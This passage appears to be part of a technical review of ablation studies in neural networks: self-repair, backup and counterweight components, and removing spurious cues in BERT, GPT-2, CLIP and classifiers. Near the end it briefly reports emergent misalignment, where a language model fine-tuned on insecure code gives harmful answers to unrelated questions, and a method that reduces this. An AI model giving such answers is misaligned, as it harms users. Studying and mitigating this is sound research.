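Models do lean heavily towards one answer on HANS. The fine-tuned baselines in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailed" for 94.7% of the pairs. Half of the pairs are not entailed, so the baselines got at most 10.6% of that half right. Adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the input shifted the answers strongly towards "not entailed". That shift would look like a huge improvement if accuracy were measured only on the not-entailed pairs.

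Bhaskar and colleagues did score both answers when they repeated the experiment on GPT-2. The "since" pairs in HANS resemble the "if" pairs but are entailed: "Since the artist slept, the actor ran" does imply that the actor ran. Three of the core heads gave these results, with d′ calculated from the two accuracies:

| Head removed | Accuracy on "since" pairs (entailed) | Accuracy on "if" pairs (not entailed) | d′ |
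|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 47.4% | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 34.5% | 1.03 |
| 4.9 | 91.9% | 34.5% | 1.00 |
| 5.5 | 85.1% | 57.6% | 1.23 |

Accuracy on the "if" pairs falls by 13 points or rises by 10, while accuracy on the "since" pairs moves in the opposite direction. The changes in d′ are small, given a standard error of about 0.07 for each value. Most of the effect in GPT-2 therefore looks like a change in how readily the model answers "entailed".

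The same may be true of BERT, but accuracy on entailed pairs might not show whether it is. Suppose the intact model gets 95% of them right. If removing head 4.0 only made BERT more likely to answer "entailed", by enough to explain the 41-point loss on swaps, accuracy on entailed pairs would rise to just 99.8%. Comparing the model's raw scores for the two kinds of pair, as AUROC does, would be a better test. The MNLI result rules out a large general shift towards "entailed", since many MNLI pairs have other answers and accuracy barely changed, but there could still be a shift confined to pairs that share most of their words.

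### Larger language models

Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with seven billion parameters or more may generalise differently. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated their experiment at that scale by removing single heads and measuring accuracy on both the original task and a diagnostic set. Related experiments have had mixed results.

The closest study is *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024), which removed the 50 strongest induction heads from each of eight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In one test, the models sorted objects into sports, plants and animals after seeing some examples. In the shifted version, arbitrary symbols replaced the category names, so the models had to work out from the examples what each symbol meant.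 Removing the heads had little effect on the normal prompts but lowered accuracy on the symbol prompts much more than removing 50 random heads did. The "Mary and John" task gave the same result when symbols replaced the names. Song and colleagues suggest that memorised facts are enough for the normal prompts. They chose the heads using repeated random tokens, not the test prompts, so selection can't explain the difference.

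Their results on school maths problems are less consistent. The shifted set took 12 problems from a standard test called GSM8K, changed the numbers and replaced names and objects with symbols. Each cell below gives accuracy after removing induction heads, then after removing the same number of random heads:

| Model | Heads removed | GSM8K | Shifted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 0 | 59% | 87% |
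| Llama2-70B | 250 | 1% / 50% | 10% / 76% |
| Llama3-70B | 0 | 89% | 96% |
| Llama3-70B | 150 | 86% / 89% | 61% / 98% |
| Llama3-70B | 250 | 51% / 87% | 51% / 94% |

With 150 heads removed, Llama3-70B resembles BERT, losing 3 points of accuracy on the familiar problems and 35 on the shifted ones. With 250 removed, it loses 38 and 45. Llama2-70B loses nearly all its accuracy on both. Song and colleagues suggest that the models need to copy intermediate results while working through either kind of problem. Whether removing heads affects accuracy differently on familiar and shifted problems can therefore depend on the model, the task and the number of heads.

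More recent work mostly prunes models to save computation. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) removed experts from DeepSeek-R1, which are alternative feed-forward blocks that the model uses only a few of for each token. With the remaining experts chosen using maths problems, the model scored 79.17% on a maths competition and 46.11% on a coding test. With them chosen using coding problems, it scored 38.00% and 61.11%. Parts that look dispensable on one dataset therefore matter on another. But because maths and coding are different tasks, the result doesn't reveal a hidden dependence within one task, as the swaps did in BERT.

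In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing heads that seemed redundant on a language-modelling benchmark reduced verbatim reproduction of memorised text by 44–94% across three models. Performance on the benchmark held steady or improved, but the heads had been chosen using that same benchmark. Memorised text is the opposite of shifted data because the model has seen it in training. A component can therefore seem unnecessary on an ordinary test and still matter for unusually familiar inputs.

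*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) again used HANS, this time with a newer model, Gemma 3 1B, and scaled the output of selected heads instead of removing it. Multiplying the output by 0.8 lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 51.6%, and multiplying it by 1.5 raised accuracy to 54.9%. These changes are small, and without scores for the same scaling on ordinary inference pairs, we can't tell whether the heads matter more on shifted data.

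Heavy pruning can even do more relative damage on the data used to guide it than on other data. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) reports LLaMA2-13B's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on two text collections, WikiText2 and PTB. WikiText2 was the main source of text for deciding what to remove. When an existing method called FLAP kept only 30% of the model, perplexity rose by a factor of 244 on WikiText2 (from 10.98 to 2,676.82) and by a factor of 71 on PTB (from 54.42 to 3,872.98).

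## Why can in-distribution accuracy survive the loss of a component needed elsewhere?

Removing one attention head from BERT lowered its accuracy by 0.4 points on ordinary sentence pairs and by 41.3 points on pairs with subject and object swapped. In-distribution accuracy could survive such a loss for at least four reasons. Other components may do the lost work, a heuristic may be enough for in-distribution inputs, accuracy may be too coarse a measure to show the damage, or the ablation may also release a component that had been opposing the removed one. Several of these can be true of the same component.

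### Direct and total effects

To tell these explanations apart, researchers look at the model's scores as well as its answers. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, so the model is right when the margin is above zero.

McGrath and colleagues call a component's effect through its own term in the final sum the direct effect, and its effect through all routes, including changes in later components, the total effect. For an ablation:

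total effect = direct effect + response of later components

The response includes any change in the final layer normalisation, which rescales the sum. Measuring the two parts takes three runs:

1. Run the intact model and save every component's output.
2. Ablate the component and let everything after it respond. The change in the margin is the total effect.
3. Ablate the component again, but freeze the later components by overwriting their outputs with the saved ones, and keep the original rescaling. The change is now the direct effect.

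*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the right token's score. If ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

The response of later components to an ablation can also harm performance. A head that mainly supplies information to later heads may have no direct effect on the output, so ablating it does damage only through those heads. Freezing every later component would then make the head look useless. To measure how much particular backups compensate, a researcher should freeze only those backups.

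### Other components take over

*Self-repair* occurs when other components change after an ablation and restore part of the lost behaviour. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a seven-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a named athlete plays. For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer could also break later ones.

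"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which layer 20 contributed much more after attention layer 18 was ablated. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the score of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss in that token's score.

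GPT-2 small has well-documented backup heads for the "Mary and John" task. Three heads called name movers help copy the right name to the output. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing all three lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups lowers the margin by a further 0.57. That drop is only about half the rise in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components respond when the backups are frozen.

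Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Joint ablation alone is weaker evidence of self-repair than freezing, because it also detects duplicate components that don't adjust to each other's removal. In the invented network that compares two numbers, neither component's output changes when the other is removed, so freezing that output would make no difference.

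Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on general text by ablating single heads in several model families. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the score.

They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to layer normalisation, which divides the final sum by a factor S that grows with its size. Ablation usually shrinks the sum, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and the remaining contributions count for more. When nothing else responds, their formula amounts to:

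new score = (S / S′) × (old score + change in direct contribution)

The factor S / S′ is the same for every token, so it can't change which token has the highest score. This kind of repair can restore part of a score but can't prevent the ablation from making an answer wrong, so surviving accuracy must have another cause.

The bracket researchers conjectured that backup components work on in-distribution data and fail under distribution shift. They did not test this or identify any backups in their models.

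Two results give some indirect support to the idea that backups depend on the input. After ablating a head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons in the last layer that did the most repair on each token. Even among tokens with strong repair, the only ones they considered, no neuron made the list more than 16% of the time. They also note that GPT-2's backup heads copy names on some general text without any ablation, so "backup" describes their role on one kind of prompt. However, neither result compares in-distribution and shifted versions of the same task.

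In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without feed-forward layers on clean arithmetic sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers in the test sequences. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in one layer left accuracy, averaged across layers, close to its level without ablation. Accuracy therefore held up with shifted inputs and missing heads at once, which counts against any general claim that compensation fails under shift. But the average could hide a large drop from ablating heads in one layer, and the experiment doesn't show which components, if any, compensated. Garg and Beck also treat recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

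### A heuristic is enough for familiar inputs

ID accuracy can also survive without any repair. A component may supply information that changes the answer only where a heuristic fails, and such inputs may be rare in ID data. If removing the component does nothing to the other inputs, then:

E_D(C) = share of inputs in D that need C × accuracy lost on those inputs

If 1% of the ordinary sentence pairs needed BERT's head 4.0 as much as the swapped pairs do, and the rest did not need it, removing the head would lower accuracy by 41.3 points on that 1%. ID accuracy would fall by 0.4 points overall, which matches the measured drop. The 1% is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that the ID drop can be this small even if no other component takes over for the head.

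In the bracket task the share can be zero, because counting is enough for every ID string.

Heads in larger models also seem to matter on few inputs. Rushing and Nanda found that heads had substantial direct effects on only a small fraction of tokens, and measured average self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. An average over all tokens would mostly reflect tokens where the head contributed little.

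To test this explanation, a researcher can split the ID test set by whether the heuristic gives the right answer, then measure the ablation effect in each part. Accuracy should drop mainly where the heuristic fails. This split is possible for the sentence pairs, because word overlap sometimes gives the wrong answer in ordinary data, but not for ID bracket strings, where counting always gives the right one. Where the heuristic is right, the drop should stay small even when the researcher freezes suspected backups. If freezing them causes a large drop there, the heuristic wasn't enough by itself.

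### Accuracy hides a smaller margin

Suppose that a component adds 4 units to the margin on every input, ID or OOD. The average margins in this invented example are:

| | Intact margin | Ablated margin | Change | Answer after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 6 | 2 | −4 | Still right |
| OOD | 1.5 | −2.5 | −4 | Now wrong |

In-distribution (ID) accuracy can survive the loss of a component that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy needs if the network has a larger margin on ID inputs, where the margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. Suppose the component adds 4 to the margin on both datasets, and the average margin is 6 on ID inputs and 1.5 on OOD inputs. Removing the component lowers these averages to 2 and −2.5. Margins vary across a real test set, so suppose also that they are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of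 1. ID accuracy then falls from almost 100% to 97.7%, and OOD accuracy falls from 93.3% to 0.6%. The ablation effect is 2.3 points on ID inputs and 92.7 points on OOD inputs, although the component contributes the same amount to the margin on both.

Large changes in margin can leave the right answer ahead in real models too. Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether statements were true or false, then replaced one neuron's activation with its activation on a matching statement that had the opposite answer. The average margin fell by more than half, from 3.89 to 1.84, but still favored the right answer.

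Researchers can compare how much the ablation reduces the margin on ID and OOD data. If the drops are similar, the starting margins explain the difference in accuracy. If the margin barely changes on ID data but falls sharply on OOD data, the component has less effect on ID data. Researchers can also select ID examples whose margins before the ablation are as narrow as the OOD ones, and check whether the ablation changes as many answers.

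This explanation is plausible for the bracket models, which may have wide margins on ID strings, but it fits BERT's head 4.0 poorly. The intact model gets 83.3% of ordinary pairs and 86.7% of swaps right, so many ordinary pairs should have narrow margins too. If margins follow bell curves with equal spread, an ablation that shifted both sets equally would lower accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 44 points, but removing the head lowered it by only 0.4 points.

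### The ablation releases a counterweight

A component can also have a small total effect because a later component was cancelling much of its contribution. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a score and a later one that subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. They saw this pattern in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, where the neuron that compensated most for an ablation had usually been lowering the right token's score before it and lowered that score less afterward.

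The table compares this with a backup that is inactive until needed. In both cases, component C adds 10 to the margin.

| Other component | Intact margin | C removed | Both removed | C removed, other frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup (0, then +7) | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterweight (−7, then 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −7 |

Removing C loses 3 units in either case, and freezing the other component raises that loss to 10, so the direct effect and the response are the same in both. Removing both components distinguishes the two cases, because the loss is 10 units with the backup and only 3 with the counterweight. Measuring the other component's contribution before the ablation also distinguishes them.

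Ahmad and colleagues argue that what researchers have called self-repair generally comes from such counterweights. An ordinary ablation can't show how a later component responds to a partial loss, so they weakened the signal in steps. They first identified the one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried more than half of the true/false verdict. If a is such a neuron's activation on a statement, and a′ its activation on the matching statement with the opposite answer, they set it to:

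activation at dose λ = (a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0 its activation is the same for both statements, and at −1 it has the value from the matching statement. Zero ablation can produce doses outside this range. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and a dose of +2 for the false statement, which doubles it.

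At each dose, they measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions by replacing each one's activation with its value on the matching statement, with the same treatment there, and recording how much margin was lost. For most of them, the results fitted a straight line:

contribution at dose λ = b + γλ

The constant b is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the strength of the link to the altered signal. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as the signal weakens. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1, opposing the right verdict, to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal.

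On this account, the link to the later component already operates in the intact model, and the ablation only changes its input. The contribution of a backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat through small reductions and rise later, whereas that of a counterweight should change in proportion from the start. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model family.

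The straight lines are good evidence against a backup that switches on at the same dose for every prompt, but weaker evidence against switches in general. The fits use averages over many prompts, so backups that switch on at different doses for different prompts could produce a similar line. Fitting each prompt separately would help distinguish such switches from a gradual response.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task were counterweights. But the backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* had a combined direct contribution of +0.57 before any ablation. As a group they already supported the right name, so "releasing an opponent" describes them poorly, even if the group's response follows a straight line. The two results are compatible, because a head with a positive contribution can still have a negative γ and the two studies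 measure contributions differently.

Counterweights alone don't explain why accuracy survives on ID data and collapses elsewhere. If the later component cancels 70% of the signal x on both datasets, ablation removes a net 0.3x on both. For accuracy to collapse only under shift, either the cancellation must weaken there, so that ablation removes more of x, or the datasets must differ in some other way, such as narrower margins on the shifted data. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true/false task and didn't compare ID with shifted data. A researcher could make that comparison by fitting γ separately on matched pairs from each dataset.

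Removing a component may affect familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Garg and Beck found that moving a model's internal state a small step towards the state produced by a corrupted input had a nearly linear effect on the model's scores. With the full step, the departure from linearity by the final layer was roughly six to eight times as large for inputs the model got wrong as for those it got right. They varied the whole internal state instead of one component, but a slope fitted on familiar inputs may not hold far from them.

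### Testing whether backups fail under shift

A test of the backup conjecture would remove a component C, its suspected backups B, and both together, on ID and OOD data. It would also remove C while freezing B. The patterns to expect on ID data, when removing C alone does little harm, are:

| What B does on ID data | Remove C and B | Remove C and freeze B |
|---|---|---|
| Responds as a backup | Large loss | Large loss |
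| Carries a heuristic that never needed C | Large loss | Small loss |
| Only cancels part of C's signal | Small loss | Large loss |
| Nothing relevant | Small loss | Small loss |

If the conjecture is right, the backup pattern should appear on ID data. On OOD data, removing C alone should cause a large drop in performance, and also freezing B should add little to it because B no longer makes up for C. If freezing B reduces the margin as much on OOD data as on ID data, the backups still work under shift and the conjecture is wrong for that model. This comparison requires margins because OOD accuracy may already be near zero once C is removed.

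*Conditional Co-Ablation* presents a way to find the suspected backups. It removes C first because a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant head until C is gone. It then ranks every other head by how much removing C increased the effect of ablating that head. The ranking identified GPT-2's known backups with a score of 0.94 out of 1.

The search should run separately on in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples, since the two may involve different backups, and the final measurements should use examples that were not used in the search. Freezing random sets of the same number of heads is a necessary control. In GPT-2, freezing the eight top-ranked heads reduced the margin by 0.90 units, while freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37.

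The bracket models are small enough that a researcher could skip the search and test every combination of intact and ablated heads on both datasets. A model with 12 heads has 4,096 such combinations. Backups in the feed-forward layers would need a separate test.

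## What does it mean when removing a component raises accuracy on shifted data?

A component has a negative ablation effect on OOD data if removing it raises accuracy there. If ID accuracy stays intact, this suggests the component was pushing the model towards an answer that is correct only on data like the training data. The rest of the network can still produce the right answer on ID inputs without that push. On shifted inputs, the component pushes towards a wrong answer, so removing it leaves the other components to determine the output.

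If the inference is sound, ablation can repair a model as well as explain it. Training data often contain spurious cues, such as the water behind a waterbird, that accompany the right answer but aren't part of the task. A researcher who found the components carrying such a cue could delete them without collecting new data. Three groups tried this in 2023 and 2024, and others have since re-tested and extended their methods.

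### Other reasons for a gain

These experiments usually sort test examples into groups by right answer and cue. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of Acc_g(M)

It exposes failures that an average hides when the failing group is small, but it can also rise for reasons unrelated to the cue.

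Removing a component can raise accuracy on shifted data by changing the model's output bias. For example, the model may become more likely to answer "landbird" on every image, which raises accuracy on landbirds on water and lowers it on waterbirds on land. If the component carried the background cue, removing it should raise accuracy on both of these mismatched groups. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy for every group separately.

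The same problem arises when every image in a test has the same correct label. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits that leave out unstable components of a vision model reach 94% circuit accuracy on a set of difficult photographs, where the full model gets 7%. Each circuit is specific to one class, such as digital watches. If a watch circuit is tested only on watches, it could score well by favouring "watch" for every image, so the test also needs images of other classes.

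Choosing a component by its OOD scores can also produce a gain, through the double dipping described earlier. Measuring the component again on fresh OOD data corrects the estimate of the gain, but the gain can still be misinterpreted, because a search for higher accuracy in one group may find components that bias the output against that group. It is safer to choose components by what they respond to, before looking at any OOD scores.

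The last control is to remove random components of similar size and activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses this control in an experiment where ablation lowers accuracy rather than raises it. Removing nine selected directions cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials.

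### Location heads in CLIP

CLIP is a network trained to match images with text descriptions, so it can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a description of each class. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) labels CLIP's attention heads using a pool of 3,498 short descriptions. For each head, an algorithm picks the descriptions that account for most of the variation in the head's output. Some heads specialise in colours, shapes, counting or locations.

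They then replaced the direct contributions of the location heads with their averages and tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They chose the heads from the descriptions, without using Waterbirds scores. As a control, they removed ten random heads, five times, and reported the best result. The table gives accuracy before and after for three sizes of CLIP:

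| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Overall | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Worst group, best random removal | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
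| Worst group, best change of bias (calculated) | 54.7 | 57.1 | 54.5 |

The last row estimates the highest worst-group accuracy that changing the bias alone could achieve, assuming that scores follow bell curves with equal spread. For ViT-L the limit is 57.1%, about what the best random removal achieved and far below the 72.9% from removing location heads. For ViT-H, changing the bias could have raised worst-group accuracy more than removing the location heads did, so the six-point gain from removing them is weak evidence by itself.

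Accuracy in each of the four groups is more informative. It rises in both mismatched groups in all three models, which a general preference for one answer can't explain. ViT-L fits the original inference best, because its accuracy on matched images hardly changes. ViT-H also shifted away from answering "waterbird", since its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on waterbirds photographed on water.

CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so the matched images are only a stand-in for ID data. They show waterbirds near water, as most waterbird images in CLIP's training data probably do.

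Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the removal and found a smaller gain for ViT-L. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 61.8%, and average accuracy from 72.3% to 78.5%. They also tested the removal on CounterAnimal, which includes photographs of animals in unusual habitats, such as polar bears on grass. Removing the location heads lowered accuracy on the unusual habitats in all three models, from 66.1% to 62.5% in ViT-L, whereas it should have raised accuracy if the heads only misled CLIP about such images. Heads that mislead CLIP when it chooses between two kinds of bird may therefore carry useful information when it chooses among 1,000 classes.

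Their own method replaces the human labelling with a comparison of errors. On mismatched images, it finds heads that contribute more to CLIP's decision when CLIP is wrong than when it is right. In ViT-L it found one head, and removing it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 51.8%. Adding a second step, which strengthens other heads' information about the birds, raised accuracy to 74.6%. The second step alone gave 72.9%, so most of the improvement didn't come from removing the head.

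Applying both steps to random heads lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.2%. This shows that the choice of heads matters when both steps are used, but it doesn't show what would happen if random heads were only removed. On a test of gender bias in recognising occupations, applying both steps to random heads reduced bias for the ten most biased occupations more than only ablating the chosen heads did, but it did worse across all occupations.

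### Features that a person judges irrelevant

Attention heads often have several functions, so removing a head can delete useful information along with the cue. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used smaller units in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large set. People found these features much easier to interpret than individual neurons.

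Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that most affect a classifier's decisions on the training data. A person reads texts that strongly activate each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers then set the irrelevant features to zero. The person needs no labelled examples in which the cue and the right answer disagree.

Researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that predicted profession from short biographies and was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit irrelevant and removed them.

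The published results score the same answers against both profession and gender. In the half of the test set that resembles the training data, a right answer about profession also matches gender. In the other half, exactly one of the two can match. It follows that:

matched-half accuracy = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50 points

mismatched-half accuracy = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50 points

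The last two columns below use these formulas.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Matched half | Mismatched half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

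Removing the features raised accuracy by 60 points on the mismatched half. Both mismatched groups improved, from about 24% to 76% in one and 93% in the other, so a shift toward predicting one class can't explain the gain. The classifier's agreement with gender also fell almost to chance, which is direct evidence that removing the features took away the gender cue.

However, ID accuracy fell by about seven points on the matched half, to almost exactly the level of a classifier trained on balanced data. The drop is reasonable, because the original classifier had been using gender to help classify biographies that were otherwise hard to place. When a cue is perfectly reliable in training, even the best way of removing it may lower ID accuracy, so strictly requiring ID accuracy to hold would reject a successful repair.

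Marks and colleagues also removed the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy on the balanced set. Choosing features by this OOD score gave the same average accuracy, 88.5%, as choosing them by human judgement. The reported worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%, but that figure is doubtful because, with four groups of equal size, the reported averages would then require another group to score above 100%. Removing 55 random features from the circuit would be a more useful comparison, but their results don't include it.

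Later studies automated the human's part. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) ranks features automatically, has a language model screen the top 50, and extends the test to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Scores with and without the screening correlated at 0.81. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chooses up to 200 features by their effect on the balanced set. This is quicker than asking a person, but it gives up SHIFT's main safeguard, that people can decide what to remove without seeing the OOD labels.

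### A linear model of many ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, don't interpret the components at all. Their method, COAR, estimates each component's contribution from the results of many random ablations. For one image z, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of components, such as 5% of them, and set their weights to zero.
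2. Record the model's margin on z.
3. Repeat this with many different random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components remain.

If C′ is the set of removed components, the fitted model is:

margin(z, without C′) ≈ b(z) + sum of w_i(z) over all components i not in C′

The weight w_i(z) estimates how much component i adds to the margin on image z. A negative weight means that removing the component should raise that margin. The regression fits b and the weights by minimising the squared difference between predicted and recorded margins.

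The study used 100,000 random ablations of a vision model with 22,720 convolution filters (small pattern detectors). On new random sets of ablated filters, the predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured ones. Adding up the effects of removing filters one at a time gave an average correlation of only 0.34.

One advantage is that each weight reflects a component's effect while various others are missing, but the weights still largely fail to show redundancy. Suppose either of two filters can supply the same signal and each run removes 5% of filters. When the first is missing, the second is also missing only about 5% of the time, so each filter's weight captures about 5% of the loss from removing both.

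To repair a model, Shah and colleagues compare the weights on target images, where accuracy is poor, with those on reference images. For each component they compute:

τ_i = (mean w_i on targets − mean w_i on references) / √(V_T/n_T + V_R/n_R)

V_T and V_R are the variances of w_i in the two sets, and n_T and n_R are the numbers of images in each. The method removes the components with the most negative τ.

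The Waterbirds experiment used a vision model trained on the task, with ten images of waterbirds on land as targets and ten images from other groups as references. Removing 210 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83%, while average accuracy stayed at about 87%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the group with the lowest accuracy was blond men. Removing 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85% and the average of the group accuracies from 84% to 90%, but overall test accuracy fell by five points from 96%.

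These repairs are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the removed filters carried a spurious cue. The researchers chose the filters for their effect on the weakest group, and used worst-group accuracy on a validation set to decide how many to remove. Testing on separate images prevents double-dipping from inflating the scores, but it doesn't rule out a change of bias. A filter that favours "landbird" on every image lowers the margin for waterbirds and raises it for landbirds, so the formula would tend to select that filter even if it didn't respond to the background.

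The CelebA result looks particularly open to this explanation. A model that became more likely to answer "blond" would be more accurate on blond men and less accurate on the much larger number of people with other hair colours. Comparing accuracy for all four groups before and after the removal would help test this.

### Separate routes and shared parts

Removing a spurious cue can repair CLIP and a biography classifier, but removing one attention head from BERT's heuristic core lowered its accuracy at recognising swapped sentences by more than 40 points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that ablating the heuristic components does not make the model more robust.

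The difference may lie in how the components are connected. Here are two invented networks that decide whether one sentence entails another. A positive score means "entailed", which is right for the ordinary pair and wrong for the swapped pair.

In the first network, component H adds 2 when the two sentences contain the same words. A separate component adds 1 if the words are in the same order and subtracts 1 if they aren't. In the second network, components M and N each add 1 when the sentences contain the same words. A later component subtracts 3 if the words are in a different order, but it needs M's output to detect this.

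| Network | Ordinary pair | Swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes, intact | 3 | 1 (wrong) |
| H removed | 1 | −1 |
| Shared parts, intact | 2 | −1 |
| M removed everywhere | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Only M's direct contribution removed | 1 | −2 |

Removing H raises accuracy on shifted data because the component that reads word order doesn't need H, while removing M lowers it because the later component needs M. In-distribution accuracy remains high in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to determine which network they have.

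In the last row, M's direct contribution favours the heuristic answer, but its output also supplies the information needed to overcome the heuristic. Measuring M's direct and total effects on OOD data separates these two roles. If removing only the direct contribution raises the OOD margin and removing M entirely lowers it, other components are using M's output to correct the heuristic answer.

The opposite results in CLIP and BERT could come partly from a difference in method, even if the two networks are organised similarly. Gandelsman and colleagues removed only the direct contributions of CLIP's location heads, so they couldn't damage any later component that used those heads. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced a head's output everywhere in BERT, including where later components used it.

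SHIFT and COAR change what later components receive, yet still raise worst-group accuracy. Either later components in those models didn't depend heavily on the removed parts, or the benefit of removing them outweighed the damage. The biography classifier's gain from retraining fits the second possibility, because accuracy rose on both halves of the balanced set even though the retraining again used only male professors and female nurses.

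Yeo and colleagues found some evidence of a separate route in CLIP. Ablating the heads they identified as linking bird and background harmed CLIP's recognition of the background much less than ablating the heads that represented the background. Removing such a link is more precise than deleting all information about location, which other decisions may need.

Unwanted information can also be removed during training. Casademunt and colleagues, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), choose directions that represent unwanted concepts and project them out of the activations during fine-tuning. The weights adjust to the absence of those directions, so new computations can't come to depend on them.

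They tested this on three tasks. One involved emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method cut such answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task. This is evidence that the removed directions affected what the model learned, but showing that a normally trained model depends on them when it answers would still require an ordinary ablation after training.

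## Do explanations confirmed on in-distribution data hold on other data?

An ablation tests a claim about one component, but researchers usually want to explain how a larger part of a network does its job. They often check such an explanation by building a simplified network that keeps only what the explanation includes, then counting how often its answers match the original's. As with ablations, the result depends on the data. A simplified network can match the original on almost every familiar input and still give different answers on other inputs.

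### Simplifying an attention head

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in correctly nested sequences with 20 types of bracket. The bracket models discussed earlier instead classify strings as True or False. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type.

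No training sequence had more than 10 brackets open at once. The models were perfectly accurate on new sequences whose order of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training with other bracket types, nearly perfect on orders absent from training, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. The first layer seems to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second uses that depth to find the open bracket.

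Friedman and colleagues asked how much detail the second layer's attention needs. An attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can draw on. The weight that token i gives to token j grows with the match between them:

w_ij ∝ exp(q_i · k_j)

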